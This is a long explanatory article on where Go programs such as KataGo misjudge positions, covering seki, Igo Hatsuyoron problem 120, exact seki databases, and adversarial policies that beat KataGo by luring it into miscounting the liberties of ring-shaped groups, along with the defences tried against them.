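### Why seki is hard to learn

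A simple seki should be easier to learn than a long ladder. In the example from the first section, the opponent can punish the mistake on the next move, so even a short search finds it. KataGo also plays its training games to the end, and if both players leave the seki alone, the final board correctly shows both groups alive. A program that wrongly evaluates one of the groups as dead may therefore attack it, and it loses stones when it does.

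Learning is harder when the punishment for a move comes much later. The search usually stops long before the end of the game, so the network has to judge from the shape alone that neither player can safely move there. As with ladders, games between good players contain few examples of why a move would fail. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for programs that solve positions exactly. A program that can't recognise a seki finds the outcome only when someone makes the losing move, which may be very deep in the search.

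A single liberty can also change the result. Here is the earlier example without the black stone on B1:

```
4  . X X X O O
3  . X O O X O
2  . X O . X O
1  . . O . X O
   A B C D E F
```

White's group now has an outside liberty at B1 as well as the two shared ones. If White moves first, White puts Black's three stones in atari by playing at D1. Black can't reply at D2, because the enlarged black group would have no liberties and White would still have one at B1, so White captures the three stones. If Black moves first, Black fills B1 and the position is a seki again.

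Müller points out that a seki collapses if the opponent captures the stones around it, so a local search can establish only that a group gets at least a seki or at most a seki. Whether the seki holds may depend on whether a large group elsewhere survives. A network that recognises the local shape correctly can still be wrong about the seki if it misjudges that other group.

### Unusual shapes and scoring rules

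In *A mysterious corner*, a thread on Life In 19x19, Yakago asked why KataGo's evaluation of one corner seki varied so much with the scoring rules. Wu replied that the network gets little data on strange seki shapes because there are many of them and they are not very common. He estimated that in a complex seki, KataGo's score could easily be wrong by a third to half a point, and sometimes by about a point. Its estimated winning chances could be wrong by a few percentage points, or in rare cases by as many as ten.

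These errors are much smaller than treating a living group as dead. In Yakago's position, KataGo recognised the seki and gave it roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance of collapsing later, through a ko or an exchange of groups. It was less accurate about the effect on the score.

Under area scoring, the players normally divide all 361 points between them, so the margin before White's bonus is odd. A bonus of 5.5 then always produces the same winner as 6.5, while 7.5 can produce a different one. Yakago's seki leaves an odd number of points neutral, which makes the margin even. Now 6.5 and 7.5 are equivalent, and 5.5 is the one that can change the winner. Yakago compared the seki with another way of playing the same corner. These were White's winning chances according to KataGo:

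| White's bonus | Without the seki | With the seki |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 6.5 | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| 5.5 | 50.1% | 43.3% |

The large drop correctly comes between 7.5 and 6.5 without the seki and between 6.5 and 5.5 with it. Wu had not been sure the network would get this right. He thought the small drop from 57.2 to 54.1 percent was also reasonable, since the seki might still collapse and make the margin odd again.

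The score estimates were less consistent. Lowering White's bonus from 7.5 to 6.5 points should reduce White's lead by one point, but with the seki on the board, KataGo's estimate of that lead rose from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

Japanese rules make the problem harder because they give no points for eyes in a seki. Yakago tested this by letting White capture a single black stone in the corner while Black passed. Under Japanese rules, KataGo's estimate for White then fell by a point, which suggests it had been counting a point White was not entitled to. People who write rules also have trouble with seki, and *Territory in Seki and the Problem of One-Sided Liberties* calls a rigorous definition of it "surprisingly difficult".

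KataGo added Japanese-style rules in the training run that began in December 2019. The release notes, *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, warn that some kinds of seki "may still confuse it a little". Wu thought KataGo might be slightly worse than other programs at certain seki, because it has to learn how these positions interact with many board sizes, bonuses and rule sets.

Part of the trouble may have come from batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network. During training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of positions, but during play it uses fixed values, which can be a poor fit for a channel that is active only in rare positions. The Leela Chess Zero project found such a fault in positions where a pawn was about to promote. According to its documentation, KataGo seemed to have similar problems with rare seki under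 different rules, and they improved in runs without batch normalisation, though nobody tested this carefully.

A training target for seki would be a more direct remedy. The release notes mention many changes to the training targets but don't list them. The later documentation describes extra outputs that predict the value and score a few turns ahead, but none for seki. Since it covers only some of KataGo's methods, such a target may still exist.

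### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

The *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a collection of 183 Go problems that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled in 1713 for his best students. Problem 120 fills the whole board, with Black to play, and many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. The task is to find the best possible score for both sides.

It centres on a hanezeki, a rare kind of seki. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that one player has a string of more than a dozen stones in atari, which also cuts the opponent's groups apart. The opponent would normally capture the string, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the larger capturing race around it, so both sides play on with the string still in atari.

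*About Hanezeki* (Redecker, 2016) describes the classic form, in which neither side profits from resolving the standoff. It usually involves five groups, compared with two in the simple seki above, according to *Circular Hanezeki* (Igo Hatsuyôron 120). Problem 120 adds a temporary seki, which makes the fates of the upper and lower parts of the position less dependent on each other. This allows two main variations with nearly equal scores, one in which the race continues and one built around a capture, according to *The Additional Temporary Seki* (Igo Hatsuyôron 120).

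People also find these shapes hard. *A Dormant Volcano*, about Igo Hatsuyôron problem 120, mentions an 1835 problem book that shows a finished hanezeki among other curiosities, but not as a problem to solve. In 2011, Thomas Redecker, Harry Fearnley and Joachim Meinhardt, three amateurs studying problem 120, described a related ring-shaped seki that they considered a new type. Players had spent years on the problem and published books about it without agreeing on a solution.

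Wu described his own attempt in 2019 in *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo. As far as he knew, every earlier program almost completely failed to understand the problem, including the KataGo version from June. The programs missed key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and they judged the fights too imprecisely for a position where one liberty can decide a race and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. In the interview, Wu called a normally trained program "basically hopeless" on this problem. A network that has learned that a large group in atari is normally lost will wrongly apply that lesson to the hanezeki.

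### Training on one position

Wu started from the best network of the June run and trained it for another week on 28 graphics processors. The network still learned from self-play, but about 70 percent of the games began from positions in problem 120. The other 30 percent were ordinary games, which kept it from forgetting how to play normally.

About a sixth of the problem games began from the original position. The rest began from later positions in human solutions or in the program's own preferred lines. Variations branch as they continue, so most of these positions were near the end, with little left to decide. Wu made later positions less likely to be chosen, so that each stage of the problem came up about equally often. He did not give KataGo any information about which moves people thought were best or who was ahead.

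He also adjusted White's bonus at the start of each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, with a little random variation. Ordinary training mainly rewards winning, so a program that is 20 points ahead gains little from finding a move worth one more point. With a fair bonus, a single point could decide the game.

KataGo's preferred solution changed often during the week, and it rediscovered various human solutions. It found the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the human analysis, only in the last few days. By the end, it responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights and confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found. It also suggested three new moves. The best human line had Black winning by three points, but with these moves KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two.

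The network still made mistakes. In some lines its estimates were far from the results of deeper analysis, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Wu called the training informal and ran no controlled comparison. The human variations among the starting positions may have been essential, and he didn't know whether a program trained only from the original position would have explored enough to find the same ideas. He also asked whether a program could learn such problems with less computation than a full training run for each one.

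The work continued with much less hardware. Friday9i reports in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that a 40-block version trained for 11 months, mostly on two graphics processors. Redecker, an expert, examined successive networks for blind spots that self-play had missed and sent the positions they misjudged back as new starting points. When the networks eventually learned these, he looked for more.

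In February 2022 the group announced that the problem was "potentially" solved. The main line has 205 moves, and White wins by one point, or by two if the starting position is assumed to include a captured black stone. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, KataGo found this line in less than four months and kept to it for seven more, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. The result is therefore fairly stable but unproven, and the group acknowledges that it may have missed a crucial move.

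Even a very small board can contain a seki that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a position in which White abandons a lost capturing race at the top and turns the whole left side into a seki where White has two eyes and Black has none. These eyes count as points under area scoring but not under Japanese rules, so the black move that allows the seki is a mistake only under area scoring. KataGo has a blind spot around this line in live analysis. It found the right answer only when a program built a large stored tree of 7x7 positions and kept expanding the doubtful parts.

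### A database of seki

Exact solvers can remove this uncertainty, but only in much simpler positions. Tsai and colleagues worked on 7x7 Killall-Go, a variant in which Black plays the first two moves and has to capture every white stone. White wins if any group survives, even in seki.

Their solver could already recognise pass-alive groups, but a group in seki doesn't qualify, so the solver kept searching positions that White had already won. Tsai and colleagues built a database to recognise them:

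1. They generated every connected shape of five to eight points and surrounded it with a single white group.
2. They placed black stones around the white group so that it had no outside liberties.
3. They filled the inside with black stones in every way that left two or three points empty.
4. They searched each position twice, once with each player moving first. The first player had to change the position and could not simply pass. If the player who moved first lost in both searches, the position was a seki.

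About 8 percent of the positions (254,342 of 3,055,322) were seki. The calculation took less than eight hours, nearly all of it on the eight-point shapes. Each additional point multiplied the time by roughly 30, so nine-point shapes would probably take more than a week on the same computer.

During a search, the solver looks up an area when the last move was inside it or part of the white group around it. If the area is in the database, White has won and the solver can stop searching that branch. Experts had chosen one opening because it was likely to lead to a seki. Without the database, the solver had not solved it after a day, but with the database it took 482 seconds. In two common openings, the database reduced the solving time by 10 and 18 percent.

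The solver divides its work into smaller searches, which the paper calls jobs. Tsai and colleagues sampled 10,000 jobs from the first of these openings and grouped them by how many of the final positions in the search matched the database:

| Final positions in the database | Jobs | Solved without database | Solved with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,580 | 94.13% | 94.13% |
| Up to 10% | 3,856 | 33.87% | 85.68% |
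| 10% to 50% | 389 | 6.68% | 91.77% |
| 50% or more | 1,175 | 3.40% | 100% |

Even a small share of seki stopped the solver from finishing most jobs. The sample comes from an opening chosen for its seki, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary Go.

The database covers only fully enclosed areas. It leaves out seki whose shared liberties lie outside such an area, and some that depend on an eye elsewhere in the white group. Müller adds that on a small board the stones may not fully enclose an area until late in the game, but a person can often foresee the seki before then. Wolf instead uses rules that identify the simplest seki from how the groups share liberties. These rules require every important group to have exactly two liberties and exclude kos, so they don't cover anything as complicated as a hanezeki.

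### Rare patterns in life-and-death problems

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) shows more clearly how a network's judgement can differ from a proven result. It examines seven problems from a dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun. The solver works out which part of the board matters to the result and ignores moves elsewhere. A small network with five residual blocks suggests moves and estimates values, but the solver keeps searching until it has proved whether the group lives.

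In two of the problems, the network rated the losing side as almost certain to win, at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both problems involve a rare technique called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays back into the empty space to capture some of the opponent's. In Problem 6, Black can live, but the network favored White after one move. In Problem 7, White can live, but the network favored Black after White's correct first move. The search eventually lowered Black's value in Problem 7 to −0.95, and the solver proved the correct result in both problems.

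The study suggests that the training data contained too few such patterns and proposes adding more, but it did not test this explanation. *Ishinoshita* is not seki, and the network is far smaller than KataGo's, so these errors are weak evidence of how often KataGo misjudges a seki. They do show that a network can misjudge a rare pattern with extreme confidence.

Some of the solver's disagreements with the book were not errors. In Problem 4, it found a second correct answer that the book doesn't mention. In Problem 3, one version of the solver chose a move that the book rejects because Black lives with less territory, but the solver's only goal was to keep the group alive.

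### No error rate for seki

No one appears to have published a modern neural-network Go program's error rates on a set of seki positions. Huang and Müller's test, described earlier, covered only older programs. Wu's figures for KataGo are estimates from experience, and problem 120 is a single extreme case.

The closest systematic test, Husna and Müller's *Analysing KataGo* (2025), concerns endgames. It compared KataGo with an exact solver on puzzles in which the players' main groups are already safe and only small areas remain. On 22 difficult puzzles that the solver could analyse, an 18-block KataGo network chose a correct move 61.8 percent of the time without search and 77.3 percent with 100 visits. As searches grew larger, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move with a small search but a losing move with a larger one.

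The same method would work for seki. Researchers could place patterns from the Killall-Go database on a full board, add or remove an outside liberty, and compare KataGo's ownership predictions with the exact results. This would give an error rate for small, enclosed seki and show whether the network's predictions change correctly when one liberty changes the outcome.

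## 2019 to 2023: liberty counting fails on large and ring-shaped groups

There is much better evidence that programs misjudge large groups short of liberties than that they misjudge seki, though the first reports were also anecdotes. A participant in *Missing Mates* (2018), a discussion of the chess program that grew out of Leela Zero, recalled that Leela Zero used to put its own groups into atari "all the time". In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), a 2-dan player posted a game in which a later version estimated its winning chances at up to 90 percent but missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with 10,000 playouts.

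Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that Go programs occasionally fail to see that one side can capture stones on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would have judged correctly. In his 2019 post for Jane Street, Wu listed large-scale fights among the known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. He suspected that self-play explores some strategies too little, and he saw similar failures in programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

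### Why long groups are hard to count

Ordinary code counts a group's liberties by starting at one stone, visiting every connected stone once and listing the empty points it finds, but a convolutional network has no such list.

Adding up each stone's liberties overcounts when stones in a group share a liberty. Suppose three black stones sit on D4, D5 and E4 with nothing around them. Individually they have two, three and three liberties, a total of eight, but the group has only seven because D5 and E4 share E5. A network can correct this within a single 3x3 square. Long groups are harder because information about their liberties has to travel from stone to stone. The two ends of a C-shaped group may be almost touching on the board but more than twenty steps apart along the stones. Information could cross the gap directly, but the network would have to keep track of which group it belonged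 to.

In a discussion on LessWrong, Wu compared this process to a game of telephone and described a counting method that a network could easily learn. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, and the network has so far counted three liberties to its east and one to its west. The next layer passes four to the western neighbour and two to the eastern one, and the stone's own total is five. After enough layers, every stone has the full count. This works for any group that branches like a tree, because every path along its stones comes to an end.

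In 2019 Wu believed that liberty inputs like KataGo's removed blind spots about liberty shortages, though a program might still misjudge whether a group was alive. In 2022, an opponent trained to find KataGo's weaknesses showed that he had been too optimistic.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues took KataGo's strongest network at the time, which had 40 blocks, and kept it fixed. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat this network, which they call the victim.

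The adversary started from random play with a small network of six blocks. It had no access to the victim's weights, but its search could run the victim's network on any position. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does. The adversary's search chose its own moves by a version of the PUCT rule and drew the replies from the victim's policy, so it could find moves that worked against this opponent even if a good player would refute them. The adversary trained only on its own turns, so it did not learn to imitate the victim.

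A random player has almost no chance of beating KataGo, so the adversary first faced an early KataGo network without search. It moved on to a stronger network whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the final network, the team gradually increased KataGo's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072 and raised the required win rate to 75 percent.

The first attack exploited passing rather than liberty counting. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, while stray enemy stones still kept most of KataGo's territory from counting under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own unconditionally safe territory, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test. But the patch created a weakness in seki. When passing was the only good choice,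 the patched KataGo had to play into the standoff and lose its stones, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

Repeating the training against the defended victim produced an attack on large groups. The training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14 percent of the computation needed to train KataGo's own network. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

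A Go expert on the team reviewed games from the whole training run. Early on, the adversary had no consistent strategy, but after about 220 million training steps it regularly lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by kos and single stones in atari. The victim often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. Most of these groups were not rings. KataGo's liberty inputs had therefore not removed the old blind spot, at least when it played without search. With 4,096 visits, the victim almost never lost this way.

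From about 270 million steps, the adversary mainly attacked cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a closed ring around other stones. By the end of training, at 545 million steps, it could also beat victims that used a lot of search.

### How a ring is captured

Wang and colleagues analyse one game in which the victim plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opens so badly that Black's estimated winning chances exceed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, White starts building a small group, which would normally be dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere White stays mostly on the second and third lines, leaving Black the centre.

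Black surrounds the small group with stones that join into a ring. From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones inside the ring to help trap it, and surrounds the ring from outside over more than a hundred moves. Wang and colleagues suspect that Black leaves many of these moves unanswered because it is already strong in that area.

Until move 189, Black could save the ring and win by a huge margin with a move that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. After move 189 the ring can't escape, although the game continues for another 109 moves.

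In games like this, the victim's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first, as it did during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 of one game. The adversary's estimate changes more gradually. That doesn't show that its small network counts liberties correctly, because the network learned to predict results against this particular victim.

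The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the attack to human players. It tells them not to worry if they seem to be losing the capturing race, because the program will usually play elsewhere instead of defending its ring.

### How often the attack works

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these tests:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
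|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The results for the undefended network show that the attack doesn't depend on the ban on passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72 percent figure is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, but the true rate is very likely above one half.

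Most games end with a large margin because the adversary gives up much of the board to set its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, lists ten sample games against the defended victim with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

The team's expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the victim had formed a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let the victim escape. One reason was that the adversary's search modelled the victim as playing without search, so it sometimes failed to predict the victim's defence. In the other six, the victim broke out, often with ordinary moves that weren't clearly responses to the threat.

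The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at the game, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Against KataGo on smaller boards, it won only at 12x12 and above, the same sizes at which it formed rings. Its wins therefore come from a particular weakness in KataGo rather than from better play overall.

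### What more search changes

The adversary wins less often when the victim searches more, but this alone doesn't prove that search helps KataGo judge rings. A victim with more search might simply form fewer of them. To test its judgement directly, the expert took ten games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, the expert found the last position that the victim could still have won, and the team gave KataGo more visits there:

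| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a correct move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search does help, but training against stronger victims taught the adversary to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against a victim with 1,600 visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by the final version against a victim with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

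Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits in each position. It still chose a losing move every time. The sequences are short compared with a 48-move ladder, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the failure. If the network rates the ring as safe, it also rates most continuations as easy wins, and the search is unlikely to concentrate on the few moves that save the ring.

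### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF with 80,000. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search still used KataGo's policy to predict these opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

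These programs also seem to misjudge rings, despite the adversary's low win rates against them. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type, on individual positions by hand and wrote that all of them "very massively misevaluate" cyclic groups. He suggested that their playing styles might make the rings harder to set up, but thought the win rates were lower mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

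Wu had noticed the misjudgement a couple of years before the attack, as he explained in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The adversary was the first program trained to produce such positions. Wang and colleagues had not known of the weakness when they started.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong player, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He placed a group for the program to surround, then enclosed the ring of stones around it and captured the ring before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

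Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. FAR AI's *Human games* also reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo program that was then the strongest available there. He captured a ring in the game he lost too, but the program still had enough points to win.

He even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones. A top human player with that head start would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one network's weights.

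### Counting round the ring

Wu's explanation is that the network's counting method has no way to stop when a group forms a ring. Here is a simple example, with X for Black and O for White:

```
11 . . . . . . . . . . .
10 . . O O O . O O O . .
9  . O X X X X X X X O .
8  . O X O O O O O X O .
7  . O X O . O . O X O .
6  . . X O . O . O X . .
5  . O X O . O . O X O .
4  . O X O O O O O X O .
3  . O X X X X X X X O .
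2  . . O O O . O O O . .
1  . . . . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H J K L
```

Black's 24 stones form a ring with four liberties: F10, K6, F2 and B6. The white group inside has two eyes and is safe.

Suppose each layer passes the liberty counts one stone further in both directions, as in Wu's example. After six layers, the count at C9 includes the liberties at F10 and B6. After twelve, the counts from both directions have reached the opposite corner at J3, and C9 has the correct total of four. But the counts keep moving around the ring, and after 24 layers each direction has contributed all four liberties, so the total is eight.

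If a white stone replaces the black one on J3, the remaining 23 black stones are still connected and have the same four liberties, and the white group inside still can't get out. But the black chain now has two ends where the counts can stop.

| Layers | Count at C9 with the ring closed | Count at C9 with White on J3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 48 | 16 | 4 |

If Black needs six liberties to win a capturing race, a ring with four liberties is lost, but miscounting them as eight makes it look safe. A trained network won't follow this exact arithmetic, but the example shows how one stone that barely affects the real position could reverse the network's evaluation.

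The same error can occur with eyes. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes a network that in effect moves along a group in every direction and counts its eyes, its liberties or both. On a ring-shaped group, it would count the same eye two, three or four times, which could make a doomed group look alive.

This would help explain why KataGo's liberty inputs don't prevent the error. They mark only groups with three or fewer liberties, so the ring in the diagram is unmarked until White fills one of its liberties, and by then it may be too late to save the ring. In one of Pelrine's games, the ring could no longer escape at move 189, although it still had several liberties, and he captured it at move 237.

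In other games the inputs must have marked the ring in time. In six of the 25 wins against 1,600 visits, the capture came only three moves after the victim's last chance. The adversary played just two of those moves, including the capture, so the ring can have had only two or three liberties left. But if the network wrongly evaluates the ring as having two eyes, a mark showing two liberties may not change that evaluation, because a safe group with two small eyes also has just two liberties.

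Wu's best evidence comes from many positions he edited so that the surrounding group no longer formed a ring but the inner group stayed trapped. The network usually judged the edited positions correctly, whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the inner group. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises the objection that repeated counting can't fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his view, since the failures appeared only when there was a large ring.

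Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are harmless because they are very common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape. Wu estimated that fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games contain a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. Even in those games, the wrong method may give the right answer by luck, because a ring can live with eyes that would be useless to another group. A network therefore gains little from learning a more complicated method. In self-play, neither side has much reason to attack a ring that both evaluate as safe.

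Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was roughly right, or at least that convolutions and the shortage of examples were the main causes. Convolutions may matter less than he thought, since a later page of FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a transformer-based program had the same weakness.

### Layers 25 and 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared pairs of positions in which a small change, such as swapping the colour of one stone, opened or closed a ring. They chose changes that did not affect the best move or which groups were alive. They then ran the 40-block network on both positions without search and compared its internal activations.

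At layer 25, the two sets of numbers were fairly similar. At layer 26, about three-fifths of the way through the network, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a position from a real game and in one the team had constructed, but not in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the change was unrelated to the ring.

The team also compared the original network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. On the same board, the two networks differed most clearly in the same channels at layer 26. This suggests that these channels are involved in how KataGo evaluates rings and that the extra training changed them.

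Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may only be reacting to an earlier mistake, because the two networks already differ in earlier layers. At each layer, they divided the largest difference between the networks by the original network's largest value. This ratio became pronounced around layer 16, and especially around layers 21 and 22.

The comparison doesn't show that the channels count liberties either. They could reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which also changes when a ring opens or closes. That would fit a third pair of positions, in which the ring was safe either way and the difference in these channels was fainter. In Du's experiments on Leela Zero's ladders, Du replaced a channel's numbers and measured how the chosen move changed. A similar test on KataGo could show whether these channels cause the misjudgement. Tracking how the numbers grow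 from layer to layer around rings of different lengths would test Wu's counting hypothesis more directly.

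## 2022 to 2026: training on failing positions and changing the architecture

If programs misjudge rings mainly because rings are so rare in self-play, the simplest remedy is to put more of them into the training games. Wu had taken this approach with problem 120 in 2019. In December 2022 he began adding rings to KataGo's main training run, but in a far smaller share of the games.

It wasn't clear how much training on failing positions would help. In image recognition, training a network on altered images that fool it often leaves it just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum discussion from the time of the first attacks, one participant hoped that Go would be easier because each attack so far had exploited a clear concept, such as passing or cyclic groups. A network might learn these concepts one by one until no obvious ones were left. It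 wouldn't have to judge every position correctly, because search could fix the remaining errors once its judgments were roughly right.

### Starting games from chosen positions

KataGo first used this method in its normal training for complicated openings. *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021) discusses one of them, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which begins with an invasion of the corner. This opening has so many traps that some lines were blind spots for programs without special training.

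According to *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for a group of KataGo networks, positions from human games and other outside sources made up 5 to 10 percent of the training data and served as starting points for self-play. Some were "hint" positions, each with a surprising move that might be good, which KataGo had to search more deeply. KataGo still played the games itself, so it learned from their results rather than simply copying the outside moves.

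Without the hints, a training search may never try a move to which the policy assigns a very low probability, and then the network learns nothing about that move.

For the rings, Wu chose positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, some showing the same ring with different numbers of liberties. These examples reward the network for counting liberties, whereas training only on rings that die might teach it that all rings die.

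Other examples varied the number of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it separately, so that the owner eventually has to fill the eye to save them. In the middle of the board, players usually call an eye false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu explains that this rule fails for rings, because the stones on either side of the eye are also connected the long way round and the opponent can't cut them apart. A ring can live with two such eyes, a shape called a two-headed dragon. People also find it confusing at first, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

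At first only about 0.08 percent of self-play games, or one in 1,250, started from these positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

### The adversary adapts

*Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website about the attacks, gives results for a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of adversarial training. A table on the page compares them with the results of the original attack on the June 2022 network.

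| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 118 of 2,000 (5.9%) |
| May 2023 | After further training | 4,096 | 188 of 400 (47%) |
| May 2023 | After further training | 100,000 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

Without search, the old network had lost every game to the original adversary, but the new network defended well. With 1,600 visits, the new network won all 400 games. A tiny share of the training games was enough to stop this particular opponent.

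The team then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it recovered much of its success. It still captured rings, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97 percent to about 56 percent. It had apparently switched from one kind of ring to another rather than learning to exploit all of them.

The attack's extra training took about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor, roughly half as long as the original attack. The team guessed from the trend that a win rate above 90 percent at 4,096 visits might take around 10,000 days. Training on Wu's positions had therefore considerably increased the computation the attack needed, and the team thought that much more training on such positions might eventually make the attack impractical.

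### Three defences against new attacks

Tseng and colleagues, who included several members of the original team, tested three defences: training on positions chosen by Wu, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network built from transformers instead of convolutions. They trained new adversaries against each defence, because one that stops only an old attack offers little protection from an opponent who can look for another.

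They proposed three standards for a robust program:

- **Human robustness.** There should be no point in a game where an ordinary player could take over from the program and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows everything chooses the moment, but the player gets no hindsight.
- **Training-compute robustness.** An adversary should need a lot of computation to learn to beat the program. Training an equally strong program from scratch already gives a 50 percent win rate, so a successful attack is interesting only if it costs much less than that.
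- **Inference-compute robustness.** The program's results against the adversary should improve quickly when it searches more. For comparison, the team measured how much extra search helps a program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount.

These are the main results. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the total compute used to train each adversary with that used to train the network it attacked.

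| Defended network | Adversary | Network's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
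| Nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

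None of the defended networks met the first standard. In the main ring attacks, a person could save the ring by capturing the small enemy group inside it, which has few liberties and cannot be defended.

### Larger rings

The KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had 18 blocks, but each block contained two ordinary residual blocks, so they were nearly as deep as the 40-block network that the original adversary attacked. They had trained on ring positions for about 12 and 17 months, respectively.

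In February 2024 Wu also added positions from the two attacks on the December network. Even so, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that won 75 percent of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits. The rings in its games were longer and larger than those in the original attack.

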